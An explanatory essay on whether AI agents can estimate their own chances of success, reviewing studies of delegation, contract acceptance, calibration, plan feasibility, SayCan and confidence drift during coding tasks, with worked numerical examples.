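Models do less well when they have to estimate their own chance of success. In the delegation game of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, delegating carries no penalty, so a model should hand over every question on which its own chance of being right is below its teammate's accuracy. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate who had been right every time. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although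 they were better than average at those.

Agents on longer tasks also tend to ask for help too rarely. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require information only a person can provide. Most frontier agents never asked for it, and delivered plausible but wrong work. A fixed penalty for asking is also a simplification, since a busy person may not answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can either search documents or ask a person, who in some settings is available only a quarter of the time. When the person's availability is limited, one agent's question may delay another's, so the downside of asking depends on who else is waiting.

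### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had models act as software contractors and choose which jobs to attempt. Each contract was a short Python task that paid \$1 for a correct solution and cost \$1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had one attempt and learned the result. The model was offered nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier estimates, decisions, code and results.

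The researchers took tasks from two pools: 271 that every model had solved in advance, and 193 that every model had failed. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to order solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine, and they built one sequence for each. At every position, therefore, half of the contracts were solvable, and the results so far gave no hint about the next one. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so they replaced the few tasks on which these two differed from the rest.)

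With even stakes and half of the tasks solvable, the expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_S - a_U),$$

where $a_S$ is the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts and $a_U$ the share of unsolvable ones. Perfect choices earn 0.50. Accepting everything earns 0, and so does declining everything or tossing a coin. A model that accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 0.20.

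Some models learned to earn more and others did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made about zero profit throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began similarly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though its own record showed that it failed about half the time.

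The models that earned more had barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Profit can rise while AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, whereas profit also depends on the cutoff above which the model accepts a task. Suppose a model estimates 95% for 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 70% for all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepts everything and earns 0. If it raises the cutoff to 80%, or lowers all its estimates by 25 points, it earns 0.20 with the same AUROC. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its cutoff a little and lowered its estimates a little, but its acceptance rate fell much further than its estimates.

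A better cutoff can only partly make up for estimates that don't distinguish well between tasks a model would complete and tasks it would fail. A companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, applied different cutoffs to estimates that models had given for single tasks. GPT-4.1 earned nothing when its estimates were taken at face value and about 0.10 per contract with the best possible cutoff. It could have earned the remaining 0.40 only with estimates that better separated the two kinds of task.

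Weak discrimination is also useful only for some mixes of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The table shows how the profit per contract changes with the share of solvable tasks, given the same invented acceptance rates of 80% and 40%.

| Share of tasks solvable | Accept all | Decline all | Accept 80% and 40% | Perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
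| 90% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

With these acceptance rates, using such estimates to choose tasks is the best policy only if the agent can solve between a third and three quarters of them. An agent that can solve more should accept everything, and one that can solve fewer should decline everything. The companion post found the same pattern with real estimates, even after the researchers picked the best cutoff for each mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

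The experiment also can't show whether the models used knowledge of themselves. Every model could do the solvable tasks and none could do the others, so a good general sense of which Python tasks are hard for language models would have been enough to score the full 0.50. General knowledge may help a lot with this kind of decision. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that runs before the agent starts, uses only fixed properties of the programming task, and reaches an AUROC of 0.841.

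Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, as in their first experiment, and tested no models newer than 2025. Current agents can reason at length about a contract before accepting it. To find out whether they choose better, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

### Whether decisions follow the estimates

A model can lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it uses them badly. Barkan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by testing whether each model's decisions were rational given its own estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had, since a rational agent may become more or less cautious as it gets richer. Within each group, they found the cutoff in the model's estimates that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs accounted for nearly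 all of every model's decisions.

They then used the cutoffs to calculate how much each model valued money. An agent whose estimate is exactly at its cutoff $p_T$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value it places on having $w$ dollars,

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

A cutoff of 60%, for instance, means that losing a dollar counts 1.5 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse in this sense, since they accepted an even bet only when they estimated better than even odds of success. This caution partly offset their overconfidence, and it explains how a small drop in a model's estimates could lead it to decline many more contracts.

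Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the poor results came mainly from the estimates. Part of their evidence is that every model valued more money above less, but the equation guarantees this for any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1, so that check could not have failed. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well the cutoffs fit the decisions, and a good fit may not show that the decisions were rational. If a model accepts nearly every task, a cutoff below all its estimates will fit its decisions well, even if the model ignores those estimates. The models also wrote each estimate immediately before the decision, in the same reply, and may simply have kept the two consistent.

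In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. Later they chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical ratings by models that did not reason first. The probabilities these models assigned to their answers predicted both about equally well. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The contract estimates may differ because models made them before any attempt. If they don't, a model's estimates and decisions could agree because both come from the same inclination to say yes, and correcting the stated number might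 not change the decision.

The contracts also had fixed stakes, so the results don't show whether models adjust their cutoff when the stakes change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, so the right cutoff ranged from 9% to 99%. The ten models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when told to use their confidence to decide. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5-mini answered most of the time even though its average confidence was 67%, well below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. All ten models scored higher when the researchers applied the right cutoff to the models' own confidence estimates.

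Barkan and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for even bets but too generous to models in general. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, models did change how often they abstained when the prompt gave a cutoff as a percentage, so applying a cutoff may be easier for models than working one out from the stakes. Qwen3.5-9B needed both information about the stakes and time to reason, which fits this explanation, but two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested did not adapt even though they were reasoning models. For such models, better self-knowledge would improve decisions only if something else, such as training or a simple program around the model, also set the cutoff.

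### Where accuracy matters little or overestimation pays

The use claim would not hold in general if agents often did as well with poor estimates, or better with inflated ones. Three kinds of situation come close to this.

If an agent can retry without penalty, $L$ and the cutoff are both zero, so it should attempt every task and doesn't need to estimate its chance of success. The estimate also matters little when the penalty is small. An agent that loses $k$ on each attempt and keeps trying until it succeeds loses $k/p$ on average, so the task is worth starting when $p > k/G$. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 0.1 per attempt, any chance above 1% is enough, so it hardly matters whether the agent believes its chance is 20% or 80%.

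This works only if failed attempts are harmless and use few resources, and if the agent can recognise success, for example by running reliable tests. The attempts must also be reasonably independent, because retrying doesn't help an agent that repeats the same mistake every time. Attempts can also use more computation than they appear to. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that were impossible with the tools they had. Agents used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when they failed to notice this as when they stopped early.

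A task can also be worth attempting for what the agent learns. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that initially assumes every action in every situation earns the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries actions it knows little about and replaces the assumption with what it observes. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this leads to a nearly optimal average reward in a reasonable amount of time, and they present the result as a formal justification of "optimism under uncertainty", a bias built into many such algorithms.

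A small example shows why optimism helps. Suppose the coding agent will face ten similar rewrites and can do either all of them or none. If the first attempt succeeds, it can go on to do the other nine, so the first attempt is worth making when

$$p > \frac{L}{10G+L}.$$

With the earlier figures of $G=10$ and $L=5$, the cutoff drops from 33% to about 5%. An agent that estimates its chance at 20% and considers only the current task declines all ten and never finds out whether its estimate was right, while an agent that overestimates its chances finds out after one attempt.

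Optimism of this kind helps if the agent can survive the failures, will face enough similar tasks afterwards, and revises its estimate when it fails. GPT-4.1 did not meet the last condition in the contract experiment, because it kept accepting contracts after being penalized for its failures. Even when all three conditions hold, the agent doesn't need to overestimate its ability. It would make the same choice with an accurate estimate and a calculation of what the attempt would teach it, though overestimating is simpler.

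The best-known argument that overconfidence can itself be an advantage comes from a model of contests in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009). Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that rival takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each rival misjudges the other's strength by some random amount and claims the prize if it believes it is stronger. More successful degrees of confidence then spread through the population.

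In the model, overconfidence wins if the prize is valuable enough compared with the damage from a fight. When errors about the rival have a fixed size and a random direction, the prize must be worth more than 1.5 times the damage. When the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.7 times is enough, and underconfidence wins below that ratio. In both versions, overconfidence wins only if rivals are uncertain about each other's strength. Overconfident claimants gain because a stronger rival sometimes stays away by mistake, and because they don't give up prizes they would have won.

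However, the advantage depends on the rivals' crude rule of claiming only when they seem stronger, which ignores the chance that nobody else will claim. Suppose a prize is worth 3, a fight costs 1, the rival claims half the time, and the agent would win 40% of fights. Claiming is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 3 − 1) = 1.6, so an agent that judges its strength accurately should claim even though it is probably weaker. Rivals in the model can't see each other's confidence, so a false belief doesn't affect them, and an agent that calculates its expected payoff correctly does at least as well without one.

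An inflated belief could earn an agent more than an accurate one if rivals could see its confidence and backed down because of it. Johnson and Fowler leave such bluffing out of their model. The inflated belief would have this advantage only if the agent could not feign the same confidence while knowing its real chances.

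## Choosing subgoals the agent can reach

An agent that accepts a long task still has to choose subgoals, and it needs a skill that can reach each one. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a plan as a list of steps, each with an intermediate goal, the skill chosen to reach it, and details such as which object to use. The coding agent might pair the subgoal "all dates parse correctly" with its skill at patching functions and name the function to patch. Whether this step is sensible depends on when the skill can start, what state it is likely to produce, and how often it works.

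### Skills and their preconditions

The standard definition of a skill in reinforcement learning is the option, described in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option consists of a set of situations in which it can start (the initiation set), a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An option can also time out, so a robot may stop in front of a door that is still closed. To plan with an option, an agent therefore needs to know where the option tends to end as well as where it can start.

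In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) prove that, to judge whether a plan is feasible, an agent needs to know only the states in which each of its skills can start and the states each skill can lead to. They assume that the agent already has its skills and that a plan is a fixed sequence of them, with no branches for when something goes wrong. A plan is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to start every step. They treat reaching the goal as a final step that can start only once the goal holds.

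To check a plan, the agent begins with the set $Z_0$ of situations it might start in. The first skill is sure to be available if all of them belong to its initiation set $I_1$, which is also called its precondition. The agent then works out $Z_1$, the set of all situations in which the first skill might leave it, and checks that these all belong to $I_2$. It continues in the same way to the last step:

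$$Z_0 \subseteq I_1,\quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2,\quad \dots,\quad Z_{n-1} \subseteq I_n.$$

An agent that knows the preconditions and can compute each $Z_i$ can judge whether any plan is feasible. Both are also necessary, because a plan is feasible exactly when these conditions hold, so any correct test must express them in some form.

Real skills sometimes fail, so Konidaris and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. If $e_i$ is the successful execution of step $i$, the plan's chance of success is

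$$P(e_1)\times P(e_2\mid e_1)\times \dots \times P(e_n\mid e_1,\dots,e_{n-1}).$$

A failed skill often leaves the agent unable to start the next one, which lowers the next factor. The proof for this version shows only that knowing the preconditions and likely outcomes is sufficient.

Working out where a skill might lead can be arbitrarily hard if the result depends on exactly where the agent started. It is easier if the skill has a subgoal, meaning that it always brings the agent to much the same result, because the planner can then ignore how the agent got there. "Walk through the door you are facing" lacks this property because different doors lead to different rooms, but the agent can restore it by treating each door as a separate skill.

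The researchers tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle from a cooler to a cupboard. The robot had learned the preconditions and effects of its skills by running them. It needed both grippers to open the cupboard, and a light inside the cupboard kept it from seeing the markers it relied on. The open cupboard blocked the light switch. So the robot opened the cooler, switched off the light, opened the cupboard, and then went back for the bottle. The planner found this sequence in five milliseconds. Much of what it had to account for was about the robot itself, and a robot with a third arm could have picked up the bottle straight away.

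Judging a plan in advance therefore requires some knowledge of one's own capabilities. But the robot doesn't have to put this knowledge into words or represent the skills as its own. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that try something and see what happens, which can work well when failure has minor consequences.

The robot's knowledge was also approximate. Its skill for opening the cooler failed once in 13 tries, so the robot estimated a failure rate of 7.7%. If the true rate were 20%, it would still see one failure or none in 13 tries about 23% of the time. The difference matters more over several steps, because the chance that six steps all succeed is 62% if each has a 7.7% failure rate but only 26% if each has a 20% failure rate.

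### How errors grow with the length of a plan

Suppose the coding agent is choosing between two ways to replace the old library. Plan A has three large steps and plan B has six small ones. The agent believes every step succeeds 90% of the time. This is true of the small steps, but the large ones succeed only 60% of the time. For now, we assume the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Plan | Steps | Reliability per step, believed | Reliability per step, actual | Plan succeeds, believed | Plan succeeds, actual |
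|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90% | 60% | 73% | 22% |
| B | 6 | 90% | 90% | 53% | 53% |

The agent chooses plan A and succeeds less than half as often as it would with plan B. Its reasoning is sound, since fewer steps are better if all steps are equally reliable. A three-step plan beats plan B only if each of its steps works more than 81% of the time.

The error compounds with each step. If the agent believes that a step works with probability $\hat p$ and the true probability is $p$, it overrates a plan of $n$ such steps by a factor of

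$$\left(\frac{\hat p}{p}\right)^n.$$

If an agent believes it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step when the true chance is 60%, it overestimates a plan's chance of success by a factor of 1.5 for one step, 3.4 for three and about 58 for ten. Smaller errors compound too, so an agent that believes 95% when the truth is 90% overestimates a 20-step plan's chance of success almost threefold.

Correcting the agent's average overconfidence would not fix its choice. The true average reliability across the nine steps is 80%. If the agent lowered every estimate to 80%, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still choose plan A, rating it at 51% and plan B at 26%.

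Calibration matters more when plans differ in value. Suppose a ten-step plan is worth 10 if it succeeds, a three-step plan is worth 6, and each step works 90% of the time. The short plan is better, with an expected value of 4.4 compared with 3.5 for the long one. But an agent that believes each step is 97% reliable will prefer the long plan, because it estimates the values as 5.5 for the short plan and 7.4 for the long one. Equal overconfidence about every step therefore favours long, ambitious plans.

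Plan A can be the better choice if its steps are not independent. Suppose all three depend on whether the agent has understood the library's data format. The agent has understood it 60% of the time, and then every step works; otherwise, none does. Each step is still 60% reliable, but the whole plan now succeeds 60% of the time and beats plan B. Depending on how the steps are related, three steps that each work 60% of the time can give a plan any chance of success from 0 to 60%.

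Steps can also interfere with each other. The agent might succeed 90% of the time at patching either the date function or the network code alone, yet always fail to do both if the first patch renames a function that the second relies on. Similarly, the robot with the bottle could pick up the bottle and open the cupboard, but not in that order. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* warns that a plan can fail even when every subgoal is valid on its own. To rate a long plan, the agent therefore needs to know both its past success rate with each skill and how the result of one skill affects its chances with the next. This is why the formula of Konidaris and colleagues makes each factor conditional on the earlier steps.

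### SayCan

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system that combined a language model with success estimates for a kitchen robot. Language models of the time had been trained on plenty of text about housework but had no information about this robot, so a model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot did not have or could not use.

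SayCan restricts the language model to a list of the robot's skills, such as "find a sponge", and gives each skill two scores. The first is the language model's probability that the skill's description is a suitable next step for the instruction. The second is a learned value function's prediction of the reward the robot will earn by attempting the skill from its current situation. In training, the reward was 1 if people watching a video judged that the robot had carried out the skill and 0 otherwise, so the predicted reward is roughly the probability of success. SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores, adds it to the prompt, and repeats until it selects "done".

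With invented numbers, the first choice after a spill could look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Picking up a sponge seems most useful, but none is in view. SayCan first looks for one, and the chance of picking it up rises once the robot finds it.

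Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Raters judged its choice of skills correct for 84% of them, compared with 67% when the researchers removed the value functions. The gain was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the value functions raised the number of correct plans from two to seven. On the 15 longest tasks, the number of correct plans rose only from ten to eleven, because most failures came from the language model stopping too early.

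This result is weaker evidence for the use claim than it looks, because the improvement may come more from having information about the scene than from knowing what the robot is good at. The researchers kept the language model and the skills and removed only the success estimates, but the value functions that supplied those estimates were also SayCan's only source of information about the scene. Without them, the system could not tell whether there was an apple on the counter. Also, for skills that the robot had learned by imitating people, the value function came from separate reinforcement learning, so it did not describe the policy in use.

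SayCan's estimates also covered only the next skill. When the researchers added skills for using a drawer, raters judged the system's plans correct for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only 33% of them because its manipulation skills failed when chained together. The raters counted a plan as correct whether or not the robot could carry it out.

Later systems check the whole sequence before the robot moves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Text2Motion, which has a language model propose sequences of skills and then tests whether each step still allows the ones that follow. Text2Motion completed 82% of a set of difficult tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models. The result fits the point about dependent steps, although the planners differed in more than their success estimates. *Physical AI* (2026), another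 robotics survey, notes that systems like SayCan still cannot do tasks that need a skill missing from their list.

### How agents set subgoals in 2025 and 2026

Agents that work on websites and in software rarely have a fixed list of skills. A language model writes their subgoals and can easily write one that the agent cannot reach. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts at web tasks. They traced such failures partly to goals that were too distant. To address this, they broke each task into milestones and had another model judge whether the agent had reached them, which raised the success rate of Gemini models by about 10 percentage points.

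This kind of judge can detect that the agent has missed a milestone, but it does not predict whether the agent will reach the next one. The web agent in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) relies on a similar check, then either continues from its last completed subgoal or writes a new plan. An agent that could estimate its chances of success well could instead place its milestones closer together where it is less reliable.

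Some planners do make estimates in advance, but mostly about the world. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a language model that controls a simulated helper rates each possible action from 1 to 5 on three scales: how likely its assumptions are to be true, how much the action would advance the goal, and how costly or risky it is. The assumptions include whether a partner has already taken an object. None of the scales directly measures how likely the helper is to carry out the action, although "risky" could cover this. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly builds plans from a graph of dependencies between subgoals, such as having to collect wood before placing a table.

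Other agents do include predictions of success. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) trains one model to propose subgoals and to predict whether an action will succeed, so that it learns the limits of what it can do in its environment. Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe AgentPRM, which scores each step of an attempt on how likely it is to lead to success and how much progress it makes.

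Estimates of success can't help an agent much if it loses track of what its actions require. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models planning problems in ordinary English, including the requirements for each action, and checked every step against a hidden formal model. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose requirements weren't met. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Agents that could look at the current state before acting did so for only 7% of their actions. The systems also recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks, and wrongly gave up in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones.

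The models in this experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are far behind current ones and did not reason at length, so the error rates are probably much lower today. The type of error is still informative. Every action in these problems worked whenever its requirements held, so the models had no weak skills to misjudge. They failed because they did not track what their earlier steps had changed, or did not check.

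### Do strong planners need a self-model?

Results like these suggest an objection to the use claim. If better planning comes from tracking the world and looking further ahead, a strong planner may not need a model of itself.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When the model chose each move by how promising it looked, accuracy fell quickly as questions required more moves. Accuracy fell more slowly when the model simulated where its moves would lead. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the first move, and forcing a correct one made all the strategies perform equally well. Simulation improved planning without any self-assessment, but every move in this network was certain to work, so the agent had no success rates to learn.

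Knowledge of the work can also matter a great deal. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, split an office agent's decisions between three copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with one planning the next move, one picking a tool and one filling in the details. Replacing the planner with the weaker Haiku 5.5 cut the success rate by 42% according to the results table and 48% according to the text. Replacing either of the others cut it by 21% to 30%. Giving a single Opus agent that made all the decisions written instructions on typical workflows that listed the relevant tools raised its success rate from about 30% to 55%. A lack of knowledge about office procedures held these agents back. The experiment did not vary what they knew about their own abilities, so it can't show how much that knowledge would have helped.

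The objection also overlooks an estimate that many planners already contain. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation $s$ is the reward the agent can expect if it follows a particular policy $\pi$ from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s, \pi\right].$$

Here $r$ stands for the reward at each later step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and $\gamma$ is 1, then $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that an agent with this policy will succeed from $s$. This probability reflects the agent's weaknesses, because they are part of the policy. For example, a clumsy robot and a skilled one in the same kitchen have different values for the state "holding a full glass".

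Sutton and colleagues distinguish $V^{\pi}(s)$, the value under the agent's own policy, from $V^*(s)$, the value under the best possible policy. If the best policy would complete a rewrite 95% of the time and the coding agent completes it 30% of the time, a planner that uses $V^*$ will choose rewrites that the agent usually fails. A planner that uses an accurate $V^{\pi}$ will avoid them, even though nothing in it represents "I am bad at rewrites".

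So a strong planner doesn't need an explicit self-model, but it still benefits from information about its own chances of success when its skills may fail. A value function provides this information as an implicit self-assessment. The use claim still holds despite the objection if capability self-knowledge includes such estimates, but it is much weaker if the agent must be able to state them.

### What an explicit estimate adds

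A value function is reliable mainly in situations like those in its training. It also combines the size of a reward and the chance of getting it into one number. A value of 3 could mean a certain reward of 3 or a 30% chance of 10, so the agent can't tell from the number whether to look for a better goal or an easier route to the same one.

Separate estimates for each skill carry over better to new tasks, because the agent can combine them into plans it has never tried. Konidaris and colleagues show this with a computer game in which the player must find a key, open doors and bring back treasure. Their agent ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times and learned when each could start and where it led. It could then plan the whole game, which takes at least 42 skills in a row.

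Explicit estimates also make skills comparable, because a probability of success has the same meaning for any skill. Value functions trained with different rewards may use different scales, so a 5 for patching and a 7 for rewriting may not mean rewriting is the better choice. SayCan could compare its skills because they all had the same reward of 0 or 1.

An estimate in words is easier to correct. The coding agent can learn from a colleague's note that patches to this library often break. It can also ask how its chances would change if it wrote the tests first. This is useful because an agent's abilities depend on more than its network. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks when developers improve the software around it, such as its memory and its system for retrying failed steps. An agent could update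 a stated estimate as soon as it read a sentence about the new software, while a value function would need new experience.

When one model plans and another carries out the steps, the planner needs the other model's success rates, since its own are of little help. SayCan's value functions supplied such estimates, but the language model did not receive them, so it could not change its plan to avoid a skill that was likely to fail three steps later.

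## Noticing failure and recovering during a long task

A plan can stop working partway through a task, and the agent then has to notice and respond. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University showed how a robot could do this after damage to its body. The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and built 15 candidate models of its body that could explain the recording. It then searched for a movement for which the models predicted different results, carried it out, and used the result to improve the models. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out in simulation how to walk, and then walked that way for real.

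The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its old self-model, the robot repeated the process, worked out that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait to suit. The engineers had simplified this stage by having the robot re-estimate only the sizes of its limbs, not how they were connected. Robots without a self-model could already recover from damage by trial and error, but they needed hundreds or thousands of physical trials. The self-model let this robot do most of its trials in simulation.

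### The loop and the stopping rule

An agent that writes software can follow a similar loop:

1. It acts, for example by rewriting part of the parser.
2. It observes the result, such as which tests now fail.
3. It revises its estimate of the chance that it will complete the task.
4. It decides whether to continue, check its work more closely, back up to an earlier version, replan or stop.

The third step depends on what the agent's successful attempts usually look like. Suppose the coding agent begins a rewrite with an estimate of 60%, and half of the tests fail after the first day. If this happens in 30% of the rewrites that it eventually completes and 80% of those that it doesn't, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

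$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = 0.36.$$

An agent that often breaks many tests before repairing them all should lower its estimate less.

The agent can then apply a simple stopping rule. If success is worth $V$, the remaining work costs $C$, and the current estimate is $\hat p$, it should continue while

$$\hat p\,V > C.$$

When deciding whether to continue, the agent should ignore the resources it has already used, because stopping would not recover them. If it has another plan, it should compare $\hat p V - C$ for the two and switch if the new plan's value is higher. A closer check is worth doing only if the result could change the decision.

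To see what happens when the estimate stays too high, suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a rewrite and loses 1 point for each of the five stages it carries out. The first stage goes well in 60% of attempts, and the agent then always finishes. In the other 40% it goes badly, and the agent finishes only 10% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore 64%. The table compares two agents that start with this estimate, one of which never revises it.

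| Agent | First stage goes well | First stage goes badly | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises its estimate | Finishes and earns 5 | Stops and loses 1 | 2.6 |
| Stays at 64% | Finishes and earns 5 | Continues and loses 4 on average | 1.4 |

After a bad first stage, the remaining work costs 4 and returns only 0.10 × 10 = 1 on average, so the first agent stops. The second agent still expects a return of 6.4, so it continues. It earns little more than half as much as the first agent, even though its initial estimate was perfectly calibrated.

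Noticing failure early also makes more tasks worth starting. If success were worth only 7, an agent that always worked to the end would lose money on average, since 0.64 × 7 is less than 5, but an agent that stopped after a bad first stage would make an average profit of 0.8. The simple rule is slightly too cautious at the start of a task because it ignores the option of stopping later.

The rule also doesn't help an agent that always believes it has nearly finished. Suppose success is worth 10 hours of work, and the agent always thinks that one more hour gives it an even chance of succeeding. It will keep working even past 10 hours. A fixed limit on total effort would stop it without requiring any self-knowledge, but would also cut off slow attempts that would have succeeded.

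Restoring an earlier state helps an agent only if the error came after that state. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of language model agents and judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. An agent can also start afresh and keep only what worked. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) separates the question of when to abandon a run from that of what partial progress to pass on to the next one.

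### Estimates after every step

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested how well models revise their estimates. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) per task. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its answer.

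Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Instead, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

The upward drift would be a warning sign even if nobody knew which attempts had succeeded. If a model's estimates were accurate, its average estimate across all tasks would stay at its success rate from the first step to the last, because signs of success on some tasks would balance signs of failure on others. An average that keeps rising means the model gives too much weight to signs of success or too little to signs of failure.

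The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Confidence that behaves this way is a poor basis for a stopping rule, because the agent becomes more confident the longer a failing attempt continues. Several Sonnet models distinguished success from failure much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on their answer after submitting it, which suggests that they had information they were not using while they worked. Most of the OpenAI models, by contrast, became better at distinguishing success from failure as they worked.

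### Before, during and after an attempt

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro and another copy estimate the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

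| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, with an ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, with a search for bugs | 61% (0.62 → 0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

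The arrow in the last row marks the fall in AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex since its estimates before the attempt.

Gemini's attempts succeeded 22% of the time, but when it reviewed the finished patches, it predicted a 77% success rate. All three models were also slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

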